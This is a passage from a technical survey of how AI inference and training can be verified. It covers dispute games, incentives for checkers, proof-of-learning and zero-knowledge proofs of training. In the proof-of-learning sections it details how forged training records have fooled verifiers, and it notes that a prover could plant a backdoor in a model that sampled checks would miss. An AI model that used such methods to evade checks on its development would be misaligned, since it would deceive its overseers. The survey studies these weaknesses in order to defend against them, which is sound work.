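4. The challenger chooses how to settle the dispute. A proof can show whether the output lies within the worst-case rounding error, or a committee can rerun the operator and vote on whether it lies within the much tighter published limits.

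On four models with 1,000 to 5,000 operators, disputes took 11 to 13 rounds and used about 2 million gas. The challenger's extra computation was 0.39 to 1.24 times that of a forward pass. The settings TAO requires slowed ordinary serving of Qwen3-8B by 0.3%.

Yao and colleagues also searched for small errors that would change a model's answer while staying within the allowed error. Under the worst-case bounds, up to 2.4% of these attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded. Under the published limits, none did, and 1,000 honest runs caused no false disputes. But the published limits depend on a committee with an honest majority, so a single honest challenger can start a dispute but cannot be sure of winning it.

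EigenAI has the same weakness. Alves and colleagues write that one honest replica is enough to detect fraud, but punishing it requires a committee vote. The design assumes that honest checkers hold at least two thirds of the stake and that the trusted hardware in which checkers rerun private requests is secure.

### The verifier's dilemma

Optimistic schemes work only if somebody checks the results. If the penalties are high enough to stop all cheating, a checker never finds any and has no reason to spend money on checking, but if nobody checks, cheating becomes profitable again.

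Conway and colleagues describe this as a game between a provider and a checker. Suppose that running the model costs either of them $1. A provider who cheats gains $1 if nobody checks and loses a $99 stake if the checker does. A checker who catches a false result earns $90, and one who misses it loses $10. Neither "always honest" nor "always cheat" is stable. In the only equilibrium, each side acts at random:

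- The provider cheats with probability 1/(90 + 10) = 1%. At this rate, checking costs as much as it brings in on average.
- The checker checks with probability (1 + 1)/(1 + 99) = 2%. At this rate, cheating and honesty are equally profitable for the provider.

The checker therefore misses 98% of the false results. Raising the stake from $99 to $199 would not reduce cheating, because the checker would then check just 1% of the time. Raising the checker's reward from $90 to $190 would only halve the rate of cheating, to 0.5%.

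Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024) prove a more general version in *It Takes Two*. If checkers can only report "success" or "fail", honest work always passes and checking costs something, no payment scheme has a stable outcome in which everyone is certain to act honestly. When every provider is honest, a checker who reports "success" without looking receives the same payment as one who checks, without the cost of checking.

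### Ways to make checking pay

Some schemes pay for random audits out of users' fees, so that checking does not depend on volunteers. To deter cheating, the penalty must exceed what the provider saves by cheating, divided by the probability of detection. If a cheaper model saves 1 cent per answer and audits catch 5% of false answers, the penalty must be more than 20 cents. Auditors may also skip the work. In TAO, members of a committee that clears a provider receive the same fee whether or not they reran anything, so the scheme depends on most of them being honest.

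Another way to motivate checkers is to plant errors. Truebit, an early project for outsourcing computation from blockchains, inserts false results and rewards checkers who find them. If one result in 50 is a planted error and each check costs $1, the reward must be more than $50 for checkers to profit. They then have a reason to check even if no provider ever cheats, as long as they can't tell which results are planted.

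opML uses a related test, the attention challenge. The provider first posts only a hash of its result. Each checker combines its own address with the result and hashes them, and it must respond if the hash falls below a threshold. A checker who has not run the model doesn't know whether it has to respond, and it loses a deposit if it stays silent when it should have answered. Conway and colleagues give an example in which a run costs $0.001 and one checker in 1,000 must respond. Checking then pays if the deposit is more than $1. This works less well for very short results. If the result were a bare "yes" or "no", a lazy checker could hash both and see which one matches the provider's hash.

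In proof-of-sampling, which Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Proof of Sampling*, propose, the checker has to produce a result of its own. A randomly chosen server answers each request. With probability p, the protocol sends the same request to another random server, which does not see the first answer. If the answers differ, the other participants vote on who was wrong. Honesty is the only stable strategy if

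p > C/((1 − r)(R + S)),

where C is the cost of a run, R the reward, S the penalty and r the share of servers that one cheater controls. With C = $1, R = $2, S = $98 and r = 20%, p must be more than 1.25%, so the audits add little to the cost of serving.

The weak point is the assumption that two wrong answers match only if the servers collude. Two servers that independently switch to the same popular 8-bit version of a model, with the same random seed, could return identical text. Both would then pass the audit and keep their rewards.

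In *VeriLLM*, by Wang, Qu and colleagues (2025), checkers must also provide more than a verdict. Each checker commits to the intermediate values it computed, and a contract then picks random positions at which the checker must reveal those values. Wang and colleagues estimate that checking the finished text in one pass takes about 1% of the time needed to generate it, at the favourable end of the range mentioned earlier.

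### Existing systems

Several companies and research groups have built parts of these schemes. The evidence is strongest on whether runs by honest participants match and on the resources needed to settle a dispute. It is weakest on whether the incentives work when real money is at stake.

| Project | What it checks | Measured results | Assumptions and missing parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gensyn's Verde and RepOps | Training or inference, with exact agreement | Extra time of 58 to 374% | At least one honest provider; in the 2025 design, no smart contract that can act as referee |
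| EigenAI | Inference, with exact agreement on one type of GPU | 10,000 matching runs | Two thirds of the stake in honest hands; secure trusted hardware |
| TAO | Each operator's output, within a tolerance | 11 to 13 rounds and about 2 million gas per dispute on an Ethereum test network | An honest majority on the committee |
| Prime Intellect's TOPLOC | The activations behind generated text | No missed substitutions in tests with large changes | A trusted party that reruns the model |

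Gensyn's lack of a smart contract is a practical obstacle. Ethereum's virtual machine has no floating-point operations, so a contract on Ethereum cannot directly run even the single operator that Verde leaves in dispute. Arun and colleagues leave this problem to later work, along with the payments that would keep providers honest.

Prime Intellect, the company behind TOPLOC, uses its fingerprints in distributed reinforcement learning, where a model generates many answers, a program scores them, and the trainer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Generating the answers takes a lot of computation but is easy to divide among many computers. In the INTELLECT-2 run of 2025, Prime Intellect let outside contributors generate answers for a 32-billion-parameter model and used TOPLOC to check that they had run the right model. The fingerprints cover only this step, not the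 weight updates. Wang and colleagues object that the method still requires trusting whoever reruns the model.

A blockchain can also check a SNARK directly. The contract then needs no challenge window or honest checker, and it does not receive the weights. opML uses a SNARK for the small task of showing that its virtual machine starts from the state the parties agreed on. Checking proofs for whole language models this way remains expensive. FlashProve's proof for one request is almost 19 MB, whereas TAO posts only a hash and a short link for each result.

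### Why closed models do not fit

All re-execution schemes need an honest party who has the weights and the full input and can repeat the computation. The data must stay available until the challenge window closes, because challengers need it to check the result. The referee must also be reachable and enforce deadlines. Otherwise, a cheating provider could block a challenge or stop answering.

Open models can meet these conditions because anyone can download the weights and act as a checker. If a company keeps its weights secret, no independent party can re-run the model. The company could run it twice on its own servers, but both copies could return the same false answer, leaving no dispute for a referee to settle. Song concludes that neither refereed delegation nor proof-of-sampling suits a single closed provider that serves the public.

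The provider could give the weights to a few auditors. Srivastava and colleagues note that their method works for closed models only if the trainer is willing to trust auditors with the weights. Customers would still have to take the auditors' word. Xia and colleagues point out that a single party cannot use replicated execution to convince the public, whereas anyone can check a cryptographic proof.

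## Proof-of-learning and the attacks that broke it

The dispute games for training need at least two parties who run the same job. A company that trained its model alone can instead keep a record of the run, which a verifier can use to repeat parts of the training. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed such a record. The owner of a stolen model could use it to show who trained the model, because a thief normally has only the final weights. A developer who hands out training jobs to strangers' computers could also use it to check their work.

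Both uses require that a spoof, a false record that passes the check, take at least as much computation as honest training. Within months, other researchers had made spoofs that took less.

### The record and the check

The prover trains as usual and keeps four things:

- a checkpoint of the weights every k steps
- a list of the examples used in each step
- a hash of those examples
- the settings, such as the learning rate (the step size η) and the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes.

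The prover encrypts the record for the verifier, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp, so that nobody can copy it and claim to have had it first. The verifier then works through it in five steps:

1. Check the starting weights. They must either come with a record of their own or look like fresh random numbers from a known distribution. A statistical test, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, compares each layer's weights with that distribution.
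2. Measure how far the weights moved between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints.
3. In each epoch, which is one pass through the training data, pick the Q intervals with the largest movement.
4. For each of these intervals, load the first checkpoint, check the hashes of the data, and repeat the k steps with the recorded examples and settings.
5. Compare the result with the next checkpoint. If the distance is more than a threshold δ, reject the record.

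Jia and colleagues tested this on two image classifiers, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. These datasets each contain 50,000 small training images, divided into 10 and 100 categories respectively. Training took 200 epochs of 390 steps, or 78,000 steps.

With a checkpoint every 100 steps, such a run produces 780 checkpoints. ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights, so its record takes up less than a gigabyte. The same number of checkpoints for a model with 8 billion parameters would need about 12 TB at 16 bits per weight. A verifier who checks one 100-step interval in each of the 200 epochs repeats 20,000 steps, about 26% of the training, and would also see practically the whole dataset.

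Many developers save only one checkpoint per epoch. Using those checkpoints would reduce storage to 200 copies of the weights, but each epoch would then be a single interval, so checking one interval per epoch would mean repeating the whole training run.

### Setting the threshold

The threshold has to allow for rounding differences between honest runs, which accumulate over many steps. Jia and colleagues divided this error by the distance between two models trained independently from different starting weights. An error of 1 means the repeated run ended as far from the original as an unrelated model would be.

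For ResNet-20, the error was about 0.001 after a single step and 0.955 after repeating the entire run with the same starting weights, data order and settings. Restricting the software to deterministic operations reduced the full-run error only to 0.569, slowed training considerably and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point.

This is why the verifier restarts from a recorded checkpoint for every interval. It sets δ above the largest error that honest intervals produce and well below 1. The right value depends on the hardware, the model, the data, the training settings and k, so someone has to calibrate it for each kind of run.

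### The spoofs that Jia and colleagues considered

A thief who has the final weights could try to run the training backwards, by solving for the weights one step earlier and repeating this until the weights look random. Each backward step needs at least one gradient computation, so Jia and colleagues conjectured, but could not prove, that running backwards always takes at least as much computation as training. In experiments, going back 50 steps also led to starting weights that failed the statistical test.

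A thief could also splice two genuine training records. He fine-tunes the stolen model for one epoch, trains a new model from random weights for a few steps, and joins the two records. Every update is genuine except at the join, where the weights jump from the new model to the stolen one. With a checkpoint at every step, a verifier who checked 200 random steps out of 78,000 would have a 1 in 390 chance of finding the join. But the jump is much larger than any honest update, so a verifier who checks the largest updates first finds it immediately.

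Random checks are more useful when the false intervals are spread through the record. If 10% of the intervals are false and the verifier checks 20 at random, it catches the forger with probability 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%.

This calculation assumes that a false interval always fails when the verifier repeats it. If it fails only with probability d, the chance of catching the forger is

1 − (1 − 0.1d)^20.

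For d = 1/2, this is 64%. For d = 0, it is zero even if the verifier repeats every interval in the record.

### Training that leaves the weights in place

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, found a way to make false intervals pass. Adversarial examples are inputs with small, deliberate changes that cause a model to make mistakes. Zhang and colleagues instead changed the training images so that training on them would barely move the weights. The forger proceeds as follows:

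1. Draw starting values from the permitted distribution and arrange them to resemble the stolen model. The largest value goes where the stolen model has its largest weight, the second largest goes where it has its second largest, and so on. Suppose the stolen weights are (0.8, −0.5, 0.1) and the drawn values are −0.3, 0.2 and 0.6. The forger starts from (0.6, −0.3, 0.2), which is at a distance of 0.3 from the stolen weights. In the order in which they were drawn, the values would be at a distance of 1.4. The statistical test ignores the order of the weights, so it does not detect the arrangement.
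2. Invent checkpoints along the straight line from the starting weights to the stolen weights, each less than δ from the next.
3. Adjust the images for each interval until their gradient is almost zero. On CIFAR-10, ten rounds of adjustment reduced the squared length of the gradient from 61 to 0.12.

Suppose a model has a single weight, δ is 0.1, and two neighbouring checkpoints are 0.08 and 0.16. The verifier starts at 0.08, trains on the adjusted images and arrives at 0.081. This differs from the recorded 0.16 by 0.079, which is less than δ, so the interval passes even though training moved the weight only 1/80 as far as recorded.

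A spoof needs enough steps to keep neighbouring checkpoints close together, but few enough to take less computation than honest training. The table gives the range of step counts in which Zhang and colleagues met both conditions. The faster version of their attack adjusts all the images for an interval together. The third dataset consists of ten categories from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

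| Data and model | Steps in honest training | Steps in a successful spoof | The same, faster version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 78,000 | 1,000 to 4,000 | 1,000 to 6,000 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 78,000 | 1,300 to 1,700 | 1,500 to 4,000 |
| Ten ImageNet categories, ResNet-18 | 20,200 | 500 to 3,000 | 500 to 18,000 |

At the upper end of each range, the spoof took as long as honest training. If time is proportional to the number of steps, the shortest spoofs with the faster version took about 17%, 38% and 3% as long as honest training. The changes to the images were invisible to the eye. The attack also worked when the honest trainer used one half of CIFAR-10 and the forger used the other, so a verifier could not expose the forger by looking for altered copies of the honest trainer's images.

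A more direct version of the attack failed. The forger trained a new model for a while, then tried to adjust one batch of images so that a single training step would produce the stolen weights. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 whole numbers, while an update to ResNet-20 has 270,000 components, so changing the images probably can't produce most updates.

### Cheaper spoofs

Fang, Jia and colleagues, who include several of the protocol's inventors, give that explanation in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022). They found that Zhang and colleagues' attack depended on a long interval k and a loose threshold δ. The attack had used k = 100 and δ = 0.1 for CIFAR-100, and it stopped working when Fang and colleagues reduced both values by a factor of ten. The verifier is supposed to choose k, so it could easily have blocked this attack.

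Their own attack works for any k. It also uses invented checkpoints, but it doesn't alter the images and records a learning rate close to zero. A small enough rate keeps the weights in place whatever the data are, so the images can even be random.

The only remaining work is to calculate the points on the line, which takes about as much computation per interval as one forward pass. Training honestly for an interval of 100 steps takes about 300 times as much, because each step needs a forward pass and a backward pass, and the backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as the forward pass. Fang and colleagues report that their attack is more than 40 times faster than the earlier one. In this test, the verifier repeated every interval, and all of them passed with δ at 0.008.

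Another attack exploits the rule of checking the largest updates. In each epoch, the forger trains honestly for Q intervals with a very high learning rate, which produces Q large, valid updates, and then fills the rest of the epoch with small invented ones. In a test with Q = 5, the verifier picked exactly the five valid updates every time. For k = 10, an epoch has 39 intervals, so the spoof would take about 16% of the computation of honest training.

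Jia and colleagues had foreseen this problem when the forger knows Q, and had suggested adding some random checks. These would usually check invented intervals, but they would expose the forger only if the threshold were tight enough to reject them.

### Why there is no security proof

Fang and colleagues then identified three conditions for proving that no spoof exists that takes little computation. Each condition leads to an open question about how neural networks learn.

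The verifier needs the smallest threshold δ that still accepts, say, 99% of honest steps. Fang and colleagues prove that such a value exists for each step, but finding it requires knowing how rounding noise is distributed at that point in training, and nobody has a good enough model of this.

A verifier can safely check only some of the updates if those are sure to include a false one whenever the record contains one. Nobody knows how to find a subset smaller than the full record that guarantees this. Choosing updates by size is not enough, because the forger controls their size.

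Someone who knows the final weights must not be able to find a valid training path to them with less computation than training takes. A deep network has many different sets of weights that fit the data well, and independent runs end in different ones. It is unknown whether knowing one of these sets makes it easier to construct a path to it.

The last condition would still apply even if computers had no rounding noise and the verifier repeated every step, because a valid record that took little computation to produce contains no false step for the verifier to find. Such a record would also be a problem for auditors, because a company that could construct a second valid path to its weights might present a run on harmless data instead of the real one.

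So far, nobody has demonstrated such a shortcut for deep networks. Fang and colleagues tried three ways of steering a new model towards a stolen one. Reordering the training data failed because no training example moved the new model closer, either at the start of training or after 200 epochs. Artificial data also failed, since reducing the distance between the models tended to increase the training loss. A rigged optimizer reduced the distance, but the models were still far apart after as much computation as honest training takes. These experiments used small image classifiers, and a better optimizer could change the result.

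### Tighter thresholds and earlier commitments

The known attacks that rely on a loose threshold have a simple weakness, which is that the weights move much less in the repeated run than in the record. Fang and colleagues therefore propose a threshold that depends on the size of the update. If g is the recorded update and g′ is the verifier's, the verifier accepts only if

‖g − g′‖ < α·min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖).

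In the example with one weight, g is 0.08 and g′ is 0.001. With α = 1, the difference of 0.079 is far above the limit of 0.001, so the verifier rejects the interval. The rule also limits how much the two updates can differ in direction. With α = 1, the angle between them must be below 60°, because their difference must be the shortest side of the triangle they form.

This threshold rejected both Zhang and colleagues' attack and the one with a tiny learning rate. In all five runs, it accepted a model trained honestly with a learning rate 100 times smaller than usual. It is still a fairly loose rule of thumb, since the difference between the two updates can be almost as large as the updates themselves. Fang and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could get past even the best possible threshold.

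Another repair makes the prover commit to more of the run before the check. If the record contains hashes of all the training data, a forger has to prepare every altered image in advance, instead of only those the verifier asks for. A hiding commitment is enough, so the data can stay private. But this doesn't stop a forger who uses a tiny learning rate, because that attack works with any images.

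Assigning the starting weights at random would stop the forger from arranging them to resemble the stolen model. The forger would then need more invented checkpoints to cover the longer line to the stolen weights, but these take almost no computation to make. To block the attack, the verifier also has to fix the learning rate in advance.

### Making cheating unprofitable

*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme for a blockchain that pays for training, in which the details of the run are set beforehand. The task specifies the data, starting weights, learning rate and number of epochs. The order of the data is determined by a random seed, computed by hashing the previous block and the prover's identity. The prover divides the run into stages and publishes a hash of the weights after each one. After the hashes are published, the verifier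 picks some stages at random, asks for the weights before and after each, and repeats the training. The result must match exactly, so there is no error threshold to exploit.

The scheme aims to make honest training the most profitable choice, not to catch every false stage. Suppose training costs $100 and pays $200, and a cheat who is caught loses the payment but pays no fine. An honest prover earns $100. One who skips 10% of the stages spends $90. If the verifier checks a single stage, this prover passes 90% of the time and earns an average of $180 − $90 = $90. With ten checks, the prover passes 35% of the time and loses about $20 on average.

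Verifiers also need an incentive to do their work. The prover secretly trains some stages (20% in the experiments) with one of two alternative seeds, and verifiers earn a reward for reporting which seed was used. Like Truebit's planted errors, these stages give verifiers something to find even when nobody cheats. The stages are still valid training, so they do not damage the model.

Zhao and colleagues tested the scheme on small image classifiers, with training divided into 1,000 stages. Checking 50 stages took 171 seconds, or 6.1% of the 2,782 seconds that training took. Five verifiers check each run, so their combined checking time is about 31% of the training time. Every record that was false throughout failed the check.

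The guarantee covers only provers who cheat to save computation. A prover might instead want to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger activates. If changing one stage out of 1,000 were enough to plant one, 50 checks would miss it at least 95% of the time. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a prover may gain from a corrupted model and suggest adding methods that detect anomalies in training.

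An exact match is also harder to achieve in practice than in their tests, which they ran on a single computer. For different machines, they suggest high precision and a very small tolerance, which would bring back a threshold, though a much tighter one. Software such as RepOps could make the results match exactly, but with the slowdown described earlier.

### Repairs from 2025 and 2026

Newer designs still repeat parts of a run but change what the prover commits to and when. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for scientists who want to check each other's results. The scientist experiments freely, then posts a blueprint with the data, architecture and settings before starting the run to be verified. After every epoch, the scientist publishes a Merkle root of the checkpoints. Random numbers generated only after that, such as the hash of the next blockchain block,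 determine which segments to repeat. The verifier measures the error in each repeated segment relative to how far the weights moved in it, much as Fang and colleagues recommend.

If a fraction s of the segments is fabricated, k checks find at least one fabricated segment with probability 1 − (1 − s)^k or more, the formula that gave 88% above. The measured rates roughly agree. The formula holds only if the prover commits to the whole run before learning which segments will be checked. To save storage, however, the prover learns the selection after each epoch and deletes the unselected checkpoints. If the total number of checks is fixed, a dishonest prover who sees that the verifier has used them all could fabricate the remaining epochs.

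SciCheck also compares statistics of the gradients with those from the verifier's own run, which can reveal tampering that affects every step. If a cheat reverses the sign of a fraction s of each gradient's entries, the measure of useful signal is multiplied by (1 − 2s)², so reversing a quarter of the entries cuts it to a quarter of its original value. But the statistics did not reveal fabricated runs that copied genuine values; only rerunning segments of the training did.

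Verification with this method takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as much work as training the model again, because the verifier does its own run. Repeating the selected segments takes less than 1.5 seconds per submission. Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on networks with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, where it rejected up to 4.4% of honest runs.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, work at a much larger scale, with language models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Their system records every step instead of occasional checkpoints:

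1. Before and after each update, it multiplies every weight matrix by a fixed, much thinner matrix and hashes the result. This gives a short sketch of the weights.
2. It adds the sketches to a signed chain, together with hashes of the data and of the optimizer's internal state. The sketch after one step must equal the sketch before the next, so the prover cannot replace the weights between steps.
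3. It repeats randomly chosen steps while training continues, and checks that they follow the declared procedure.

A sketch is smaller than the weights, so some changes to the weights don't alter it. Liu and Sharma prove that such changes cannot be confined to a few weights, which makes them easier to catch when the system repeats a step. The method leaves an outside verifier little to compute. For the 2-billion-parameter model, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%.

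The program that signs the chain runs on the prover's own computers. The security proof assumes a cryptographically secure link to this program, which a zero-knowledge proof system could provide. The fast version instead relies on obfuscated code and assumes that the prover cannot copy, alter or imitate it. This is a weaker foundation than the difficulty of finding two inputs with the same hash, because a prover who controls the whole machine can spend as long as it likes trying.

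In *PoLO* (2025), the prover divides training into sections and embeds a watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights, in each section's final checkpoint. Each watermark depends on the previous section. The verifier checks the watermarks and the model's accuracy without repeating any training, so there is no error threshold for invented checkpoints to stay under. This design rules out the earlier attacks, but it gives up direct evidence that the declared data and training steps produced the weights.

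## Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A verifier who checks a training record by replay needs the weights, the data and enough hardware to repeat the chosen steps, and usually has to tolerate small differences between runs. A zero-knowledge proof of training would remove the need for the weights, data and hardware. The trainer proves that a declared procedure, applied to committed data and starting weights, produced the final weights, without revealing the data or the weights. The largest models with published timings have 13 billion parameters, and only small adapters were trained in those tests.

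### What the proof of one update contains

A training step has five parts, and the proof has to cover all of them:

1. Choosing the batch, the examples used in this step. In the VFT system, which Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) present in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, the trainer puts all examples in a Merkle tree before training. If a public seed determines the batches, the verifier can work out which examples belong in each one. Otherwise, the proof has to show that the hidden examples are in the tree and that the declared sampling rule selected them. Without such a rule, the trainer could use one favourable example a thousand times.
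2. The forward pass, as in a proof of inference.
3. The loss. For a language model, this is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. The logarithm needs a lookup table.
4. The backward pass. For every matrix product Y = XW in the forward pass, the trainer takes the gradient G for Y and computes GWᵀ, the gradient for X, and XᵀG, the gradient for W. Training therefore has three matrix products where inference has one. The derivatives of softmax and the activation functions need further proofs.
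5. The optimizer step. AdamW, a common optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight, m′ = β₁m + (1 − β₁)g and v′ = β₂v + (1 − β₂)g², where g is the gradient and β₁ and β₂ are fixed numbers slightly below 1. It then moves the weight by about η·m′/√v′ and shrinks it slightly. The square root and the division need lookups or range checks.

All the gradients and running averages become part of the witness. Xia and colleagues estimate that proving a single fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 2.9 TB of memory, summed over all the layers. An 80 GB GPU can make the proof only because the prover handles one layer at a time.

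A trainer that updates every weight also needs a new commitment after each step, whereas a provider that proves inference commits to its weights once. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters for an elliptic-curve commitment. At that speed, committing to a 13-billion-parameter model would take about half an hour per step. FlashProve's hash-based commitment takes about 6 seconds per billion parameters, which would still add more than a minute per step for the same model.

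Rounding causes more trouble in training than in inference because training adds up many tiny changes. By default, VFT keeps 14 binary digits after the point, so the smallest change it can represent is 1/16,384, or about 0.00006. If every update to a weight were 0.00001, rounding to the nearest multiple of 1/16,384 would leave the weight unchanged, however long the training lasted. Akgül and colleagues say that larger models may need 20 digits. The trainer also has to use the same rounding in the real run as in the proof, since every step starts from the previous step's rounded result.

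VFT's proof accepts small deviations from the exact update formula. If the tolerance were 1/16,384 per step, a dishonest trainer could shift a weight by as much as 0.6 over 10,000 steps. Attackers exploited the same kind of tolerance in proof-of-learning, though VFT's is much tighter.

### How three steps become one proof

Suppose that a model has a single weight w, and that each step moves w halfway towards a training value y. It starts at 8, and the training values are 2, 3 and 0, so the weight goes from 8 to 5, then to 4, then to 2. Recursion turns the three steps into one proof:

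1. The trainer makes a proof for each step. Each proof shows the verifier only a hash of the model's state before the step and a hash of its state afterwards.
2. The trainer runs the verification program on the first two proofs and makes a new proof that the program accepted both. The new proof also shows that the first step ended with the hash from which the second began. It therefore covers the path from 8 to 4.
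3. The trainer combines this proof with the third in the same way. The result covers the path from 8 to 2, and the verifier checks only this one.

If the hashes did not have to match, the trainer could join steps from different runs. The hashes must also cover the optimizer's running averages and the step number, or the trainer could reset the averages or repeat a step.

Folding, a related technique, merges the claims before proving them, so the trainer doesn't need a complete proof for each step. In the example, every step must satisfy 2w′ = w + y. The trainer commits to a list of values (w, y, w′) for each step: (8, 2, 5), (5, 3, 4) and (4, 0, 2). The verifier draws a random number, say 3, and the trainer adds 3 times the second list to the first. This gives (23, 11, 17), which satisfies the same equation, since 2 × 17 = 23 + 11. If the next random number is 2, the trainer adds twice the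 third list to get (31, 11, 21). The trainer then proves only that this last list satisfies the equation.

If the trainer had falsely claimed that the second step ended at 6, the first merged list would be (23, 11, 23), and the check would fail because 46 is not 34. Two errors could cancel out only with an unlucky random number. Real training steps also multiply secret values, which produces cross terms when the trainer merges two claims. The trainer has to commit to these terms before learning the random number.

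Merging the proofs for 10,000 training steps in pairs takes 14 rounds. Once training has produced all the intermediate states, different machines can prove different steps at the same time. For a whole run, Akgül and colleagues report a final proof of about 4 to 6 MB that takes less than 0.2 seconds to verify. The trainer's total work still grows with the number of steps.

### From logistic regression to language models

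Garg and others made the first practical proofs of training in 2023, for logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier. Two systems for neural networks followed, zkDL and Kaizen. According to *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026), zkDL turns the training of a convolutional network with tens of millions of parameters into a single circuit. Kaizen proves complete steps of gradient descent and combines their proofs. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) then presented a system, since renamed VeriLoRA, that proves steps of low-rank fine-tuning, which trains only a small adapter for each chosen weight matrix.

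The figures for Garg and others, Kaizen and ZkAudit come from Liang and colleagues' comparison.

| System | Model | Proving time | Proof size | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and others, 2023 | Logistic regression, about 1,000 parameters | 600 s for the run, plus 3,690 s for commitments | 350 MB | 30 s |
| Kaizen, 2024 | VGG-11 image classifier, 10.1M | 882 s per step, plus 218 s for commitments | 1.63 MB | 0.13 s |
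| ZkAudit, 2024 | MobileNet v2 image classifier, 3.5M | 328 s per step | 9 kB | 0.006 s |
| VeriLoRA, 2025 | Six language models, 3B to 13B | 122 to 249 s per step, plus 156 to 554 s for commitments | – (commitments of 136 to 233 MB) | 1.9 to 3.7 s |
| VFT, 2025 | Language model of unreported size | 16.8 to 31.2 s per step | 4 to 6 MB for the run | Under 0.2 s |

Low-rank fine-tuning was the natural place to start with language models because the large base model stays fixed. The trainer can commit to it once and needs new commitments only for the adapters. The trainer also doesn't need to compute the gradient XᵀG or keep running averages for the fixed weights. But the forward pass and most of the backward pass still go through the whole model, so proving a step takes minutes even though only a tiny fraction of the parameters change.

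Proving a training step with VeriLoRA takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. The measurements are for a batch of one text, with adapters on only one type of weight matrix and plain gradient descent instead of AdamW. Proving the fine-tuning of the slowest model on 10,000 texts, one at a time, would take 29 days on one A100. Liao and colleagues describe the commitments as covering intermediate results, so the trainer would need new ones at every step, which would raise the total to about 93 days.

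Xia and colleagues ran VeriLoRA's public code and measured 327 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model with 2,048 tokens. In their tests, verification took 14 to 31% as long as proving, compared with about 1.5% in Liao and colleagues' results.

VFT's timings are harder to interpret. At 16.8 seconds per step, with its default batch of 64 texts of 2,048 tokens each, VFT would prove training on about 7,800 tokens per second. FlashProve, which proves only inference, reaches about 110 tokens per second on one GPU, and VFT's tests used at most four GPUs. The timings may therefore be for a small model or smaller batches, or the proof may leave out part of the computation. Akgül and colleagues' estimate of how the circuit grows counts the adapters and attention, but not the multiplications by the fixed weights.

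### Proofs of private training

A developer may promise differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any single training example can affect the model. Testing the training program's outputs cannot confirm that the developer kept this promise. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) proves that a training program can pass every such test and still contain a backdoor that, when activated, outputs the training data. A verifier therefore needs evidence about the training steps.

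The standard method, DP-SGD, changes each step in three ways, set out in *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026):

1. The trainer computes a separate gradient g for every example in the batch.
2. It clips each gradient to a maximum length C by multiplying it by min(1, C/‖g‖). If C = 5, the gradient (6, 8), which has length 10, becomes (3, 4), while (0, 2) stays as it is.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise with standard deviation σC to each component, and divides by the number of examples.

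The proof can check the length limit without a square root by comparing the sum of the squared entries with the square of the limit. For example, the vector (3, 4) is within a limit of 5 because 3² + 4² is at most 5². The noise is harder to handle because a trainer who could choose it might choose zero, while a verifier who knew it could subtract it. One solution is for the trainer to commit to a secret random seed before the verifier supplies a second one. The trainer then generates the noise from both seeds and proves that it did so correctly.

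VeriDP, a 2026 system, proves that clipping and noise were applied correctly at every training step, for networks of up to 11.2 million parameters. Xia and colleagues report that proving takes 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per example on one processor core, so one pass through 50,000 examples would take between 5 hours and 5 days. Memory is the system's main limit. An earlier system, Confidential-DPproof, needed about 100 hours for a logistic regression with 41,000 parameters, and the verifier had to stay online throughout.

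Verification can take less computation for convex problems, such as logistic regression, in which every local minimum of the loss is also a global one. Training a neural network is not a convex problem. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* gives a method for convex problems whose privacy guarantee takes less computation to verify than the fastest known training algorithm takes to run. With n examples and d parameters, the verifier needs n gradients and d·⌈log₂ n⌉ random noise values.

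### Proving the result instead of the process

Liang and colleagues' system, zkLLMPoT, proves how the finished model performs on test texts instead of proving the training steps. The auditor first chooses a measure, such as the loss, and a range of acceptable values, then chooses the test texts only after the trainer has committed to the finished weights. The trainer proves the value that the committed model reaches on those texts. Because the proof covers only a forward pass, the computation it requires doesn't depend on the number of training steps.

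For 512 tokens, Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Verification takes less than half a second. These times are sums of separate measurements of the main operations on synthetic numbers, with some values interpolated. They are not timings of a complete proof for a real model.

Although the "PoT" in its name stands for "proof of training", zkLLMPoT is closer to the accuracy proofs described earlier. Liang and colleagues cite published results in which further training on biomedical text lowered a model's loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99. A proof that a committed model has a loss below 1.1 on this text would be good evidence that it handles biomedical text well. It would not show what data a company used, how many training steps it ran, or whether it trained the model at all.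 A company that had copied a competitor's weights could produce the same proof.

The protocol can also show that one committed model does better than another on the chosen texts, but it does not show how the company got from one model to the other. Liang and colleagues point out that zkLLMPoT certifies a much larger model in less time than Kaizen needs for a single training step. The two systems prove different claims, so the comparison does not show that proving training has become faster.

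### A proposal for frontier training

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a way to check the pre-training of a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B while adding about 2 to 10% to the cost of training. The trainer would keep using ordinary floating-point arithmetic and would prove only small samples of the computation:

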